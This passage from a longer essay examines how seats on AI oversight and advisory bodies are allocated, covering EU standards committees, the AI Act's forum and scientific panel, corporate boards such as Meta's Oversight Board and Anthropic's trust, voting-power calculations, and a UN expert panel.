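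Consulting only one church raises the same problem as hiring only one political activist. A Catholic adviser may notice when a chatbot misstates Catholic teaching but be no better than an engineer at noticing when it misstates Islamic law. A company that wants religious advice therefore needs people from several faiths. It also needs some people who have left a faith, since a chatbot may have to answer a teenager who is thinking of leaving one.

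## How many seats should the AI industry hold?

Companies that build AI have a larger financial interest in a board's decisions than any church or activist, and they often hold more of the seats. An early dispute over their influence involved the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission appointed the group's 52 members in 2018 from companies, universities and civil society, and their first job was to write ethical guidelines.

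Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, helped draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They included weapons that kill without human control and "social scoring", in which a government rates its citizens' behaviour. The guidelines appeared in April 2019 without any red lines and described such uses only as "critical concerns". In the newspaper Der Tagesspiegel, Metzinger called the result ethics washing and complained that industry dominated the group, that only four members were ethicists, and that the chair, a former president of Nokia, had asked to drop the phrase "red lines".

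This is one member's account, and civil society members signed the same text. The guidelines also weren't binding. When lawmakers passed the AI Act in 2024, they banned social scoring, though they left military AI out of the law. Elected politicians can overrule a timid advisory group on a subject as prominent as social scoring, but they rarely look at technical details.

### What companies can offer

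Companies know things about their products that outsiders don't, such as which tests a model failed before its release. Suppose a board wants all software that screens benefits claims to record why it flagged each claim. An engineer from a supplier might point out that the company's software stores only a final score, so the company would have to rebuild it first. Without the engineer, the board could set a deadline that no supplier can meet. Company members can also test a draft rule on a real product, and companies may follow a rule more willingly if their employees helped write it.

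But the engineer also has a reason to exaggerate. If the rebuild would take three months, the supplier gains by saying it would take twelve, and the other members may have no way to check. On the American drug committees described earlier, members with ties only to a drug's maker were more likely to vote for that drug. A large company can also pay several people to work on a board's business full time, which few charities can afford.

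An engineer who works for an AI supplier can share most of what they know with an oversight board without having a vote. The board can question the engineer as a witness and put the same questions to a rival supplier. But witnesses answer only the questions the board thought to ask, while a member reads every draft and can spot a problem nobody else noticed. A non-voting seat would keep that benefit without letting the supplier's employee decide the result.

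It also matters which companies get the seats. A hospital that buys diagnostic software and the company that makes it would each prefer the other to pay for the software's mistakes. Both count as "industry", but a board that hears only from makers will get a one-sided account of what is workable.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as software used in schools, workplaces and courts, to manage risks and use suitable data. It doesn't specify how much bias is too much. In May 2023 the Commission asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the details. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law, so the people who write them make many of the value judgements that the Act left open.

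Neither body publishes a list of those people. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and other public pages for members of the joint committee and published the results in *Bias baked in* (January 2025). It found 143 people, of whom 54 came from companies and 24 from consultancies, or 55% in total. Another 16% came from universities and think tanks, and 9% from civil society.

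The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the true share would be between 39%, if none of the 57 missing people worked for companies or consultancies, and 68%, if all of them did. Some national committees publish their members, and their corporate shares are close to the estimate. Corporate interests hold 56% of the places in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands, according to Kroet's *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report*.

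The voting rules also favour large companies. National delegations vote on the draft standards, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. The EU funds four organisations to speak for small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. One participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries, who all turned out to have the same manager, had made very similar points, which made it look as if there was consensus.

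In one dispute, big technology companies pushed the committee to adopt an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which a Microsoft employee had edited. The Commission says this standard deals with risks to the organisation, while the AI Act deals with risks to people's health, safety and rights. In the benefits office, the strict setting wrongly flags 660 people. Under the standard's definition of risk, those errors might count only if the supplier lost money or customers because of them.

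The committee agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. So the companies didn't get everything they wanted, even though they held so many of the seats. But the argument delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year, and some participants suspected that the delay suited companies that preferred the international rules.

The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that an industry majority was "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and that civil society had more experts here than in other areas of product safety. The Commission assesses each standard before giving it legal effect, and member states and the European Parliament can object. These are real checks, but reviewers who see only the finished text may not know which stricter versions the committee rejected, or who opposed them.

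Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports that the complaint was partly that the standards bodies don't have to publish participants' names or the minutes of their meetings. On 27 November 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

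The standards bodies could start by publishing each participant's employer and, for consultants, the client who pays them. At present, committees identify speakers only by name and country. Disclosure would let everyone see when several delegates work for the same company, though it wouldn't give consumer groups a vote.

### A forum with a balance rule

The AI Act deals with industry influence more directly in its rules for the Advisory Forum. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board, a group of national officials. Article 67 requires it to balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The commercial side must also balance small and medium-sized businesses against larger ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026). The Commission must consult the forum before it requests new standards.

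Applications closed in September 2025, but the Commission didn't announce the members until 1 June 2026. In the meantime, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act, mainly talked to national governments about how to apply it. In April 2026, more than 30 organisations and researchers wrote to the office. They argued in Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* that influencing those discussions took established networks and closeness to Brussels, and that groups working with the people most at risk from AI often had neither.

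Large companies needed the forum less. Haeck (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* that the engineering company Siemens helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules in the weeks before the members' names came out. An empty advisory body therefore gives an advantage to those would-be members who have other ways to reach the people in charge.

The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants. Only 36 of them (21%) represent registered non-profits, according to *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). ECNL, which holds a seat itself, argues that this share is too low for a law that requires balance.

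The figure alone doesn't prove that the Commission broke the rule. An even split would give each side 87 seats, and universities and public bodies are also non-commercial, so they could fill the 51 that the non-profits don't. But a professor of computer science isn't necessarily an advocate for people whom software has wrongly accused of fraud, so a forum could satisfy the rule and still have few members who represent affected people. Non-profit status is also only a rough guide to whose interests a member speaks for, since many trade associations have it.

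On 16 November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from each side. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy and Technology's European office, represents non-commercial views. Catarina Nunes Santos represents commercial views and is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells predictive software. The members also adopted rules of procedure, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*.

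Paired chairs can stop either side from running the meetings alone. The chairs have less control over the subjects, because the forum writes opinions when the Commission or the AI Board asks for them. In November the AI Office presented possible subjects for advice, and members could discuss either AI companions or AI agents.

### A panel without company employees

Article 68 sets a stricter rule for the Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models. They advise the AI Office on the most capable general-purpose models and can alert it to serious risks. Most work at universities, and all serve in a personal capacity for two years. The European Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

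The rule suits the panel's work. In October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. A developer's employee at that meeting would have been judging either their own employer or a competitor.

The Act requires the experts' potential conflicts of interest to be actively managed, but the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued that the Commission must eliminate conflicts, because AI companies have spent heavily on think tanks and university research. ICCL's letter, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), also warned that companies could overturn decisions in court if the panel was not impartial. It suggested that experts with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum instead.

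Excluding everyone who has ever taken industry money would rule out many people who know how to test the largest models, because they learned to do it at the companies that build them. The panel includes former OpenAI employees such as Miles Brundage. Former employees may know where a company's tests are weak, and they no longer depend on it for a salary. A sensible rule would bar current pay, current research funding and shares, and require members to disclose older ties. It would cover shares because people often keep them after they leave a company.

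### The Siemens chairman

The Commission applied a looser standard to an individual adviser. In June 2026 it appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of Siemens, as its first special envoy for industrial AI, to advise on how European industry could use more AI. The job is unpaid and runs until 31 March 2027. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament asked what would prevent "undue influence by one industrial actor".

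Snabe agreed to suspend his membership of advisory boards at Google Cloud and C3.ai, which sells AI software to businesses. The Commission said that it had safeguards in place and that chairing Siemens was not a conflict of interest. Four campaign groups disagreed, objecting that he still held C3.ai shares worth more than $4 million (The Good Lobby, *The 1st EU's AI envoy has a conflict of interest*, 2026). He also sat on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment for data centres, and Temasek, an investment fund with stakes in Amazon and Nvidia.

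The Commission's best defence is that Snabe doesn't oversee anyone. Its spokesman said it was "fully behind the AI Act" and that the adviser was there for "the other side", meaning innovation. Experience of running a large manufacturer is useful for that job. But promoting AI also involves choices between companies, such as whether to spend public money on data centres or on training for small firms. Leaving an advisory board doesn't remove an adviser's interest in that choice. An adviser with $4 million of shares gains $200,000 if a policy raises their price by 5%.

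The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which a member takes no part in decisions that affect their own interests. This works well when the conflict covers a small part of the job. A member with shares in one supplier, for example, can leave the room while the board discusses that supplier's contract. Snabe's mandate focuses particularly on AI infrastructure, including data centres. If he stepped aside whenever a decision might affect Siemens, Bloom Energy or Temasek's investments, he would have little left to advise on. When a conflict is this broad, the adviser should give up the interests or the Commission should choose somebody else.

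The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026, when the Commission had still not replied to the campaigners' June letter, according to *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). In a similar case in 2015, the ombudsman found that the Commission had failed to address concerns about conflicts of interest when it appointed the German politician Edmund Stoiber as a special adviser. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Snabe was still in post on 18 November, when he presented his plans to the AI Board.

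### Ireland's seven seats

Ireland gave industry a small share of the seats on a more powerful body, the seven-member board that oversees the country's new AI Office. The office coordinates enforcement of the Act and could come under unusual pressure, because many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. The minister approved the first board members in August 2026, and the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Minister Burke approves appointment of members to Oifig IS na hÉireann Board* (2026) describes their backgrounds.

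| Member | Background |
|---|---|
| Mary Doyle (chair) | Retired senior civil servant |
| Deirdre Ahern | Law professor |
| Michelle Kearney | Official in the department that set up the office |
| Siobhan Noble | Head of data and AI at a financial services company |
| Donal Rooney | Accountant and former finance chief |
| Alessandra Sala | Senior AI director at a digital media company |
| Alan Smeaton | Retired computing professor |

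The two company employees work for Carne and Shutterstock, according to Irish Legal News' *Mary Doyle takes the helm at AI Office of Ireland*. Neither company develops the largest models. The two employees can explain what it is like to use AI in a business, but with two of the seven votes, they cannot outvote the other members.

The larger gap is that nobody on the list works for a civil rights or consumer organisation, and nobody is there because an AI system harmed them. Doyle and Rooney do sit on the boards of charities. A board can also give industry a modest share of seats and still depend heavily on government. The law describes the office as independent, but one member works for the ministry.

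### The American duty of balance

Since 1972, the US Federal Advisory Committee Act has required each committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs. The appointing agency must also take steps to keep special interests from inappropriately influencing the committee's advice.

The reference to functions weakens the duty. If an agency sets up a committee to advise on making American chips more competitive, it can argue that chipmakers, software companies and investors are a balanced group for that purpose. If the committee's job is to advise on the effects of AI on workers, the same membership would be hard to defend. Whoever writes the committee's remit therefore influences what counts as balance. Courts have disagreed about whether judges can enforce the requirement, and Congress lets the homeland security secretary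 exempt the department's committees from the act.

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named a 22-member AI Safety and Security Board to advise on protecting services such as power and transport. Thirteen members ran companies. Some of these companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia, were in the AI industry, while Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum mostly use AI and could suffer if it failed. The board also included the leaders of two national civil rights organisations, the mayor of Seattle and the governor of Maryland. The department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees in January 2025, after the change of president.

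The first 13 members of President Trump's science council were a narrower group. Nearly all were technology founders, executives or investors, and none came from a civil rights or consumer organisation. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD sat on both bodies. The industry had a large share of the seats on each, so the main difference is whether any member had the job of disagreeing with it.

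American ethics law also distinguishes experts from representatives. An adviser appointed for their own judgement usually counts as a special government employee, and needs an exemption or waiver to work on matters that affect their financial interests. This restriction doesn't cover someone appointed to speak for an industry, because everyone expects that person to argue for it. The exception makes the person's role clear, but the other members should treat the advice as a company's case, and someone else needs to make the case against it.

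### Seats and voting power

A board's voting rule can give a group much more power than its share of the seats suggests. Suppose a binding board has 15 members, with seven from industry, three from academia, three from civil society and two from government. Suppose also that each group always votes together and that a proposal needs eight votes. Industry has 47% of the seats, which is one seat short of a majority.

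The Banzhaf index measures a group's power by how often its vote is decisive. A group's vote is decisive in any combination of groups that could pass a proposal with it but not without it.

| Groups voting yes | Votes | Decisive groups |
|---|---|---|
| Industry and academia | 10 | Both |
| Industry and civil society | 10 | Both |
| Industry and government | 9 | Both |
| Industry and any two others (three combinations) | 12 or 13 | Industry |
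| Academia, civil society and government | 8 | All three |
| All four | 15 | None |

Industry is decisive six times and each of the other groups twice, which makes 12 in total. Industry therefore has 50% of the power and the others have about 17% each. Government has as much power as academia despite having fewer seats, because its two votes are enough to give industry a majority.

A board might require ten votes in the hope of forcing broader agreement. Industry and government together have nine votes, and the three groups other than industry have eight, so neither combination can pass a proposal. Every combination that can pass one includes industry, which therefore has a veto. Industry is decisive six times, academia and civil society twice each, and government never, so government's votes cannot change any result. The shares are 60% for industry, 20% each for academia and civil society,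 and zero for government.

In the 1960s Banzhaf showed that three of the six members of a county board in New York had votes that could never change the outcome.

Taking a few seats away from industry may not help either. The next table returns to the eight-vote rule.

| Seats for industry, academia, civil society and government | Industry's power |
|---|---|
| 8, 3, 2, 2 | 100% |
| 7, 3, 3, 2 | 50% |
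| 6, 3, 3, 3 | 50% |
| 5, 4, 3, 3 | 50% |
| 4, 4, 4, 3 | 33% |

Giving industry an eighth seat doubles its power, but cutting its seats from seven to five has no effect. With five seats, as with seven, industry can win with any one partner, and the other three can win without it only if they all agree. Campaigners who secure such a cut may therefore make the board look more balanced without reducing industry's power.

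Splitting the industry group has a larger effect. Suppose large companies hold four of the seven seats and small ones hold three, and the two groups vote independently. The board then has five groups, any three of which can pass a proposal, so each has 20% of the power. This is a good argument for the AI Act's rule on small businesses, but only if the small companies are independent. A start-up that hopes to sell itself to Google, or that runs its product on Google's computers, may vote as Google would.

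The index's own weakness is that it treats every combination of groups as equally likely. If academics usually side with industry because companies pay for their research, the two groups have ten votes between them and win under either rule. The Irish council's worry about university funding would then matter more than the number of company seats. Members of real groups also sometimes vote against their group, as they should if they change their minds.

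A veto most helps those who prefer the status quo. If AI companies can sell a product until the board restricts it, a ten-vote rule protects them because industry's seven members can block any restriction. If companies need the board's approval before selling a product, the same rule works against them because those seven members need at least three more votes to approve it.

A 15-member board could therefore require eight votes to restrict a product and ten to approve one. Academia, civil society and government could then together impose a restriction without industry's consent, and industry would need support from academia or civil society to get a product approved. If the board requires ten votes for every decision, industry should have no more than five seats, because any six members who vote together can block a proposal.

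## Can a board appointed by a company be independent of it?

A voting rule that limits industry's power does little good if the company under review can replace the members, stop paying them or ignore their decisions. Google could close its 2019 council after nine days because it controlled every part of the arrangement. Most companies control only some parts, so it helps to look at each one separately.

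| Question | How a company could keep control | A protection |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | Choose people who are unlikely to object | Let existing members or an outside body choose |
| Who pays? | Refuse to renew the budget after an awkward decision | Pay years ahead into a fund the company can't take back |
| Who can dismiss members? | Decline to renew a critic's term | Give members one long term, with removal only for misconduct |
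| Who sets the agenda? | Keep the riskiest product away from the board | Let members choose what to review |
| Do decisions bind? | Thank the board and carry on | Put the board's powers in the company's charter or in law |

One weak safeguard can undo the others. Suppose a company that sells fraud-detection software can't dismiss its oversight board's members and must obey their decisions, but the board reviews only the products the company submits. The company can hold back the product that wrongly flags the most people, and the board will never rule on it.

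### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, as Meta was then called, announced the first 20 members of its Oversight Board in May 2020. The company chose four co-chairs, then picked the other 16 members jointly with them. A committee of members now selects new candidates, and the trustees who manage the board's money formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a decision on a case. Facebook also chose the first trustees, so it had a lot of influence over the original board, but it has much less over who joins now.

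Meta pays for the board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, announced that Meta had funded it through 2028. This protects members from a sudden cut, but they will need to ask Meta for more money before the end of 2028 and may be wary of annoying the company in the months beforehand.

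Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals process can take a case to the board, as can Meta, and the board chooses which cases to hear. Meta must carry out the board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law, according to the Oversight Board (2024). But the board can only make recommendations about Meta's rules, which apply to billions of users, and Meta's only duty is to respond.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, by board members Yoshino and Lemos (2026), reports that, by the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations in whole or in part. According to the board's website, Meta has implemented or is working on 60%. The figures measure different things, since a company can agree to a change long before making it. The 75% also counts small concessions as adoptions. It would be the same if Meta had fully adopted 25 of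 every 100 recommendations and one minor part of another 50.

Some of the changes have been useful. Following the board's guidance, Meta began giving users more specific notices when it removed their posts after a government reported them as illegal. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year.

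One of critics' complaints about the board is that it hears few cases. Engadget reported in *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* that the board has issued a little over 200 decisions, which can take months, and hears a tiny fraction of the millions of requests it receives. Even if it had received only two million requests, it would have decided about one in 10,000.

Regional balance is another problem. Five of the Oversight Board's first 20 members were American, while about 95% of Meta's users live outside the US, according to the board's *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*. Americans' share of the seats was about five times their share of the users. Facebook had originally planned for about 40 members, which would have left more room for other regions. In July 2026 the board had 20 members, whom it described as experts from around the world, including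 Ronaldo Lemos, who helped write Brazil's internet bill of rights, and Kenji Yoshino, an American constitutional lawyer.

Meta can also make its biggest decisions without the board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reports that a coalition of more than 250 rights advocates, fact-checkers and others told the whole board to resign, saying that Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight". Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020) announced an earlier appeal by other campaigners, made before the board had heard a case, which urged its American members to resign unless they got the power to act on voter suppression and climate denial.

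The board stayed. It had no say in Meta's decision to replace fact-checkers in the US with Community Notes, which are written by users, but it later agreed to advise the company on expanding the notes to other countries.

Working for other companies would make the board less dependent on Meta, but Meta has so far declined to allow this, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*. Bell (2026) reported in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* that no other company had publicly shown interest as of July 2026.

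### A vote that Axon could ignore

Axon's policing ethics board included law professors, technologists, community advocates and people who had run police departments. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras, and Axon agreed.

In spring 2022 the members of Axon's ethics board considered a limited trial of police drones armed with Tasers and voted eight to four against it. On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much broader plan to develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

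A more diverse board would have made no difference, because the company could ignore any vote. The resignations led Axon to pause the product, at least for a while, which the vote had not done. But a member can resign only once, and those who left had no say in what Axon did next. Even without a veto, the members would have been in a stronger position if Axon had been required to publish their advice and wait 30 days before announcing the product. The public could then have heard the objections before the company committed itself.

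### Anthropic's trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block a product, but they elect most of the company's directors, who can. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit.

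Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they can have other reasons to please it. Kahn reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. That doesn't mean Cuéllar went easy on the company as a trustee, but it shows other trustees that they could get a job there. A rule against taking one for two or three years after leaving the trust would reduce the temptation.

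Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 changed who elects the other directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, describes the earlier arrangement.

| Who elects the directors | Before the offering | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | 4 | 4 |
| Common shareholders | 2 | 3, with the founders holding 50.1% of the vote |
| Preferred shareholders | 1 | 0 |

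Anthropic's founders alone can now fill all three other seats. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The structure therefore protects the directors very well from investors, but much less well from the founders.

The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is also less secure than it looks, because one of the four is a "designated" seat. When the trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Many employees may share the trust's concerns, but they also work for the company whose products the trust is supposed to check.

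Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Nasdaq would normally require the committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust controls the board. The trust's control of the board therefore allows an executive to help challenge one of the trust's choices.

If the founders' three directors vote together and the trust's three ordinary directors do the same, neither group has the four votes it needs, so the designated director decides when the groups disagree. By the Banzhaf index, that director has as much power as either group of three. Directors don't have to vote in blocs, and most decisions probably don't divide them this way, but a proposal to delay a very profitable model might.

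An empty seat can have a similar effect. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May, which left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere. The chief executive broke ties under the company's certificate of incorporation at the time, as loops notes. The trustees could have avoided this by filling the seat sooner.

The trust's permanence is harder to judge. Yoshino and Lemos wrote in July that its governing agreement was not public and that shareholders kept little-understood powers to override the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's documents. If a large enough group of shareholders can dissolve the trust, the trustees have a reason to avoid decisions that would unite shareholders against them.

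### OpenAI's oversight bodies

In September 2024 OpenAI reorganised its Safety and Security Committee as a group of four directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired it. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sat on an earlier version of the committee but not on this one.

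The committee could delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. But the committee's members were also directors of the organisation they were checking, so they shared responsibility for its success.

In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, appealed to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They also addressed the company's Mission Advisory Council and its Safety Advisory Group, an internal group that advises management on risks. OpenAI said that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). The three replied that they had acted within the company's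 norms and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

They wanted OpenAI to keep its promise to bring outside safety auditors into the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They did not ask for their jobs back.

Whoever is right about the dismissals, the dispute points to a gap in the five questions, which don't cover how a board gets its information. Part-time directors rely mainly on the people who test a model to tell them if it is dangerous. If those people fear for their jobs, a committee with the power to stop a release may not learn of the danger in time to do so.

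Outside evaluators could give a board a source of information besides management. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, which calls on companies to give evaluators the same access as senior staff who do comparable work. Evaluators should also be able to speak to a company's board without management filtering what they say. To protect their independence, a company shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.

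### What members of Meta's board propose

Several members of Meta's Oversight Board have offered it as a model for AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos want an AI oversight board to have the power to make some binding decisions, and funding that the company can't withdraw. In their view, the board should control its own membership and draw members from around the world. Members should serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for good cause. The board should judge the company by standards that the company can't change for convenience, such as human rights law, and publish its reasons. The company should have to respond publicly even to nonbinding advice.

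Anthropic's trust does not meet several of these conditions. Its trustees serve one-year terms, and all four who were serving in October 2026 worked for American organisations. Yoshino and Lemos complain that the trust operates in "near-total opacity".

The largest companies should be able to afford to endow a board. A board that cost $30 million a year could run indefinitely by spending 4% of a $750 million endowment each year. That endowment would be 0.05% of the $1.5 trillion at which investors were expected to value Anthropic when it filed to go public.

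Suzanne Nossel, another member, took up the same subject in September. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on experience of Meta's board to assess what effective AI oversight would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. A company can likewise give up some of its freedom before it is tempted to misuse it, but only if it can't reverse that commitment.

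Nossel has also criticised the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide Claude. The Oversight Board's *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* says that the document recognises no rights for users and contains no procedure for settling conflicts between its aims. For example, if Claude refused to discuss a user's medication, the user's interests might conflict with Anthropic's view of what is good for society. Nossel objects that no independent body would decide whether Anthropic had balanced the two correctly.

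On 1 October the Oversight Board wrote an open letter to AI companies, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese news service 新浪财经 (2026), the board wrote that an oversight body must have diverse members, must not work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

These members have an interest in their own model of oversight. Their board wants to work with other companies, which could bring it new money and make it less dependent on Meta. That is a reason to check whether a board like theirs suits AI, though it doesn't make their conditions wrong.

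Yoshino and Lemos accept that moderating posts is different from governing AI, but say many of the same principles apply. This is true of funding and terms of office, which matter on any board. Deciding individual cases may transfer less well. If Meta's board orders a post restored, the post goes back up. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so overturning one answer changes nothing unless the company changes the model or its instructions. An AI board would therefore need binding power over those changes, or over the release of new models. That is much more power than Meta has given its board, whose advice on general rules the company can reject.

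### Can only the law make a board independent?

Some critics think no voluntary board can be independent enough, because the company writes its rules. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants AI companies to make decisions in the public interest and doubts that self-regulation is enough. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, looks for a form of oversight that doesn't need the industry's permission. Accountable Tech (2023) and two other civil society groups proposed enforceable rules as an alternative to self-regulation.

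Unlike a company's promise, a law can cover companies that would never set up a board. It can also fund the overseers through a levy on the whole industry, so that no single company controls their budget, and give them the power to demand documents and fine companies that refuse.

Yoshino and Lemos agree that legislation is necessary but think it is too slow to be enough, since companies may have moved on to a new generation of technology before lawmakers respond to the last one. A government can also weaken the overseers it appoints, as San Diego's mayor did by leaving seats empty. An essay in Just Security therefore argues for oversight independent of both governments and companies, combining oversight boards with civil society watchdogs, academic labs and councils of users.

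The critics' case is strongest when a decision could cost the company a great deal. A voluntary board can probably deal fairly with a complaint about a deleted post, because Meta loses little by obeying. A company is much less certain to obey a board that tells it to withhold its most profitable model.

Financial auditing shows how a law can make overseers more independent even if companies still pay them. American public companies must have outside auditors check their accounts. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, which gave the firm a strong reason to keep its client happy. Enron collapsed the next year after its false accounts came to light. In 2002 Congress passed a law that still had companies pay for their audits, but banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they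 audit and created a regulator to inspect their work. The law also moved the hiring of auditors from managers to independent directors.

A similar law could require the largest AI companies to have oversight boards. It could also set a minimum budget for each board and forbid companies to dismiss board members over their decisions. The companies would still know far more about their models than the boards did, so the law would also need to give board members access to test results and protect staff who spoke to them.

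## Who speaks for countries that build little AI?

A law that makes overseers independent works only if the government that passes it has some power over the companies, and few governments have much power over the largest AI companies. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Uganda could threaten to ban a chatbot, but the company that makes it would lose few paying customers. The report also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions about governing AI.

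The panel that wrote the report is the most ambitious attempt so far to include countries that build little AI. It reviews existing research on non-military uses of AI and reports once a year. It makes no recommendations and has no power over companies or governments.

### Forty experts

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (August 2025) sets the panel's membership at 40 experts, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list balanced by gender and region, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing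 country.

More than 2,600 people applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and the final list had 19 women and 21 men. The 40 members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has often warned about the dangers of advanced AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The table sorts the members by UN regional group, using the nationalities and short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Several members have more than one job, so the columns for employer and field are approximate. The western group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye.

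| Regional group | Countries | Members | University or research institute | Company | Other employer | Computing | Other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 15 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Africa | 54 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
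| Total | 193 | 40 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 32 | 8 |

The panel gives countries that build little AI far more seats than their share of the industry would give them, but fewer than their number would. The United States and China have two seats each, but would have 35 between them if seats were allocated by the number of notable models built in 2025. Allocating seats by number of countries would cut the western group from 15 seats to six.

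The panel is less balanced by field. All 12 members from Africa and Latin America work in computing, so the panel's philosopher, economist, doctor and journalist all come from Europe or Asia.

### The American objection

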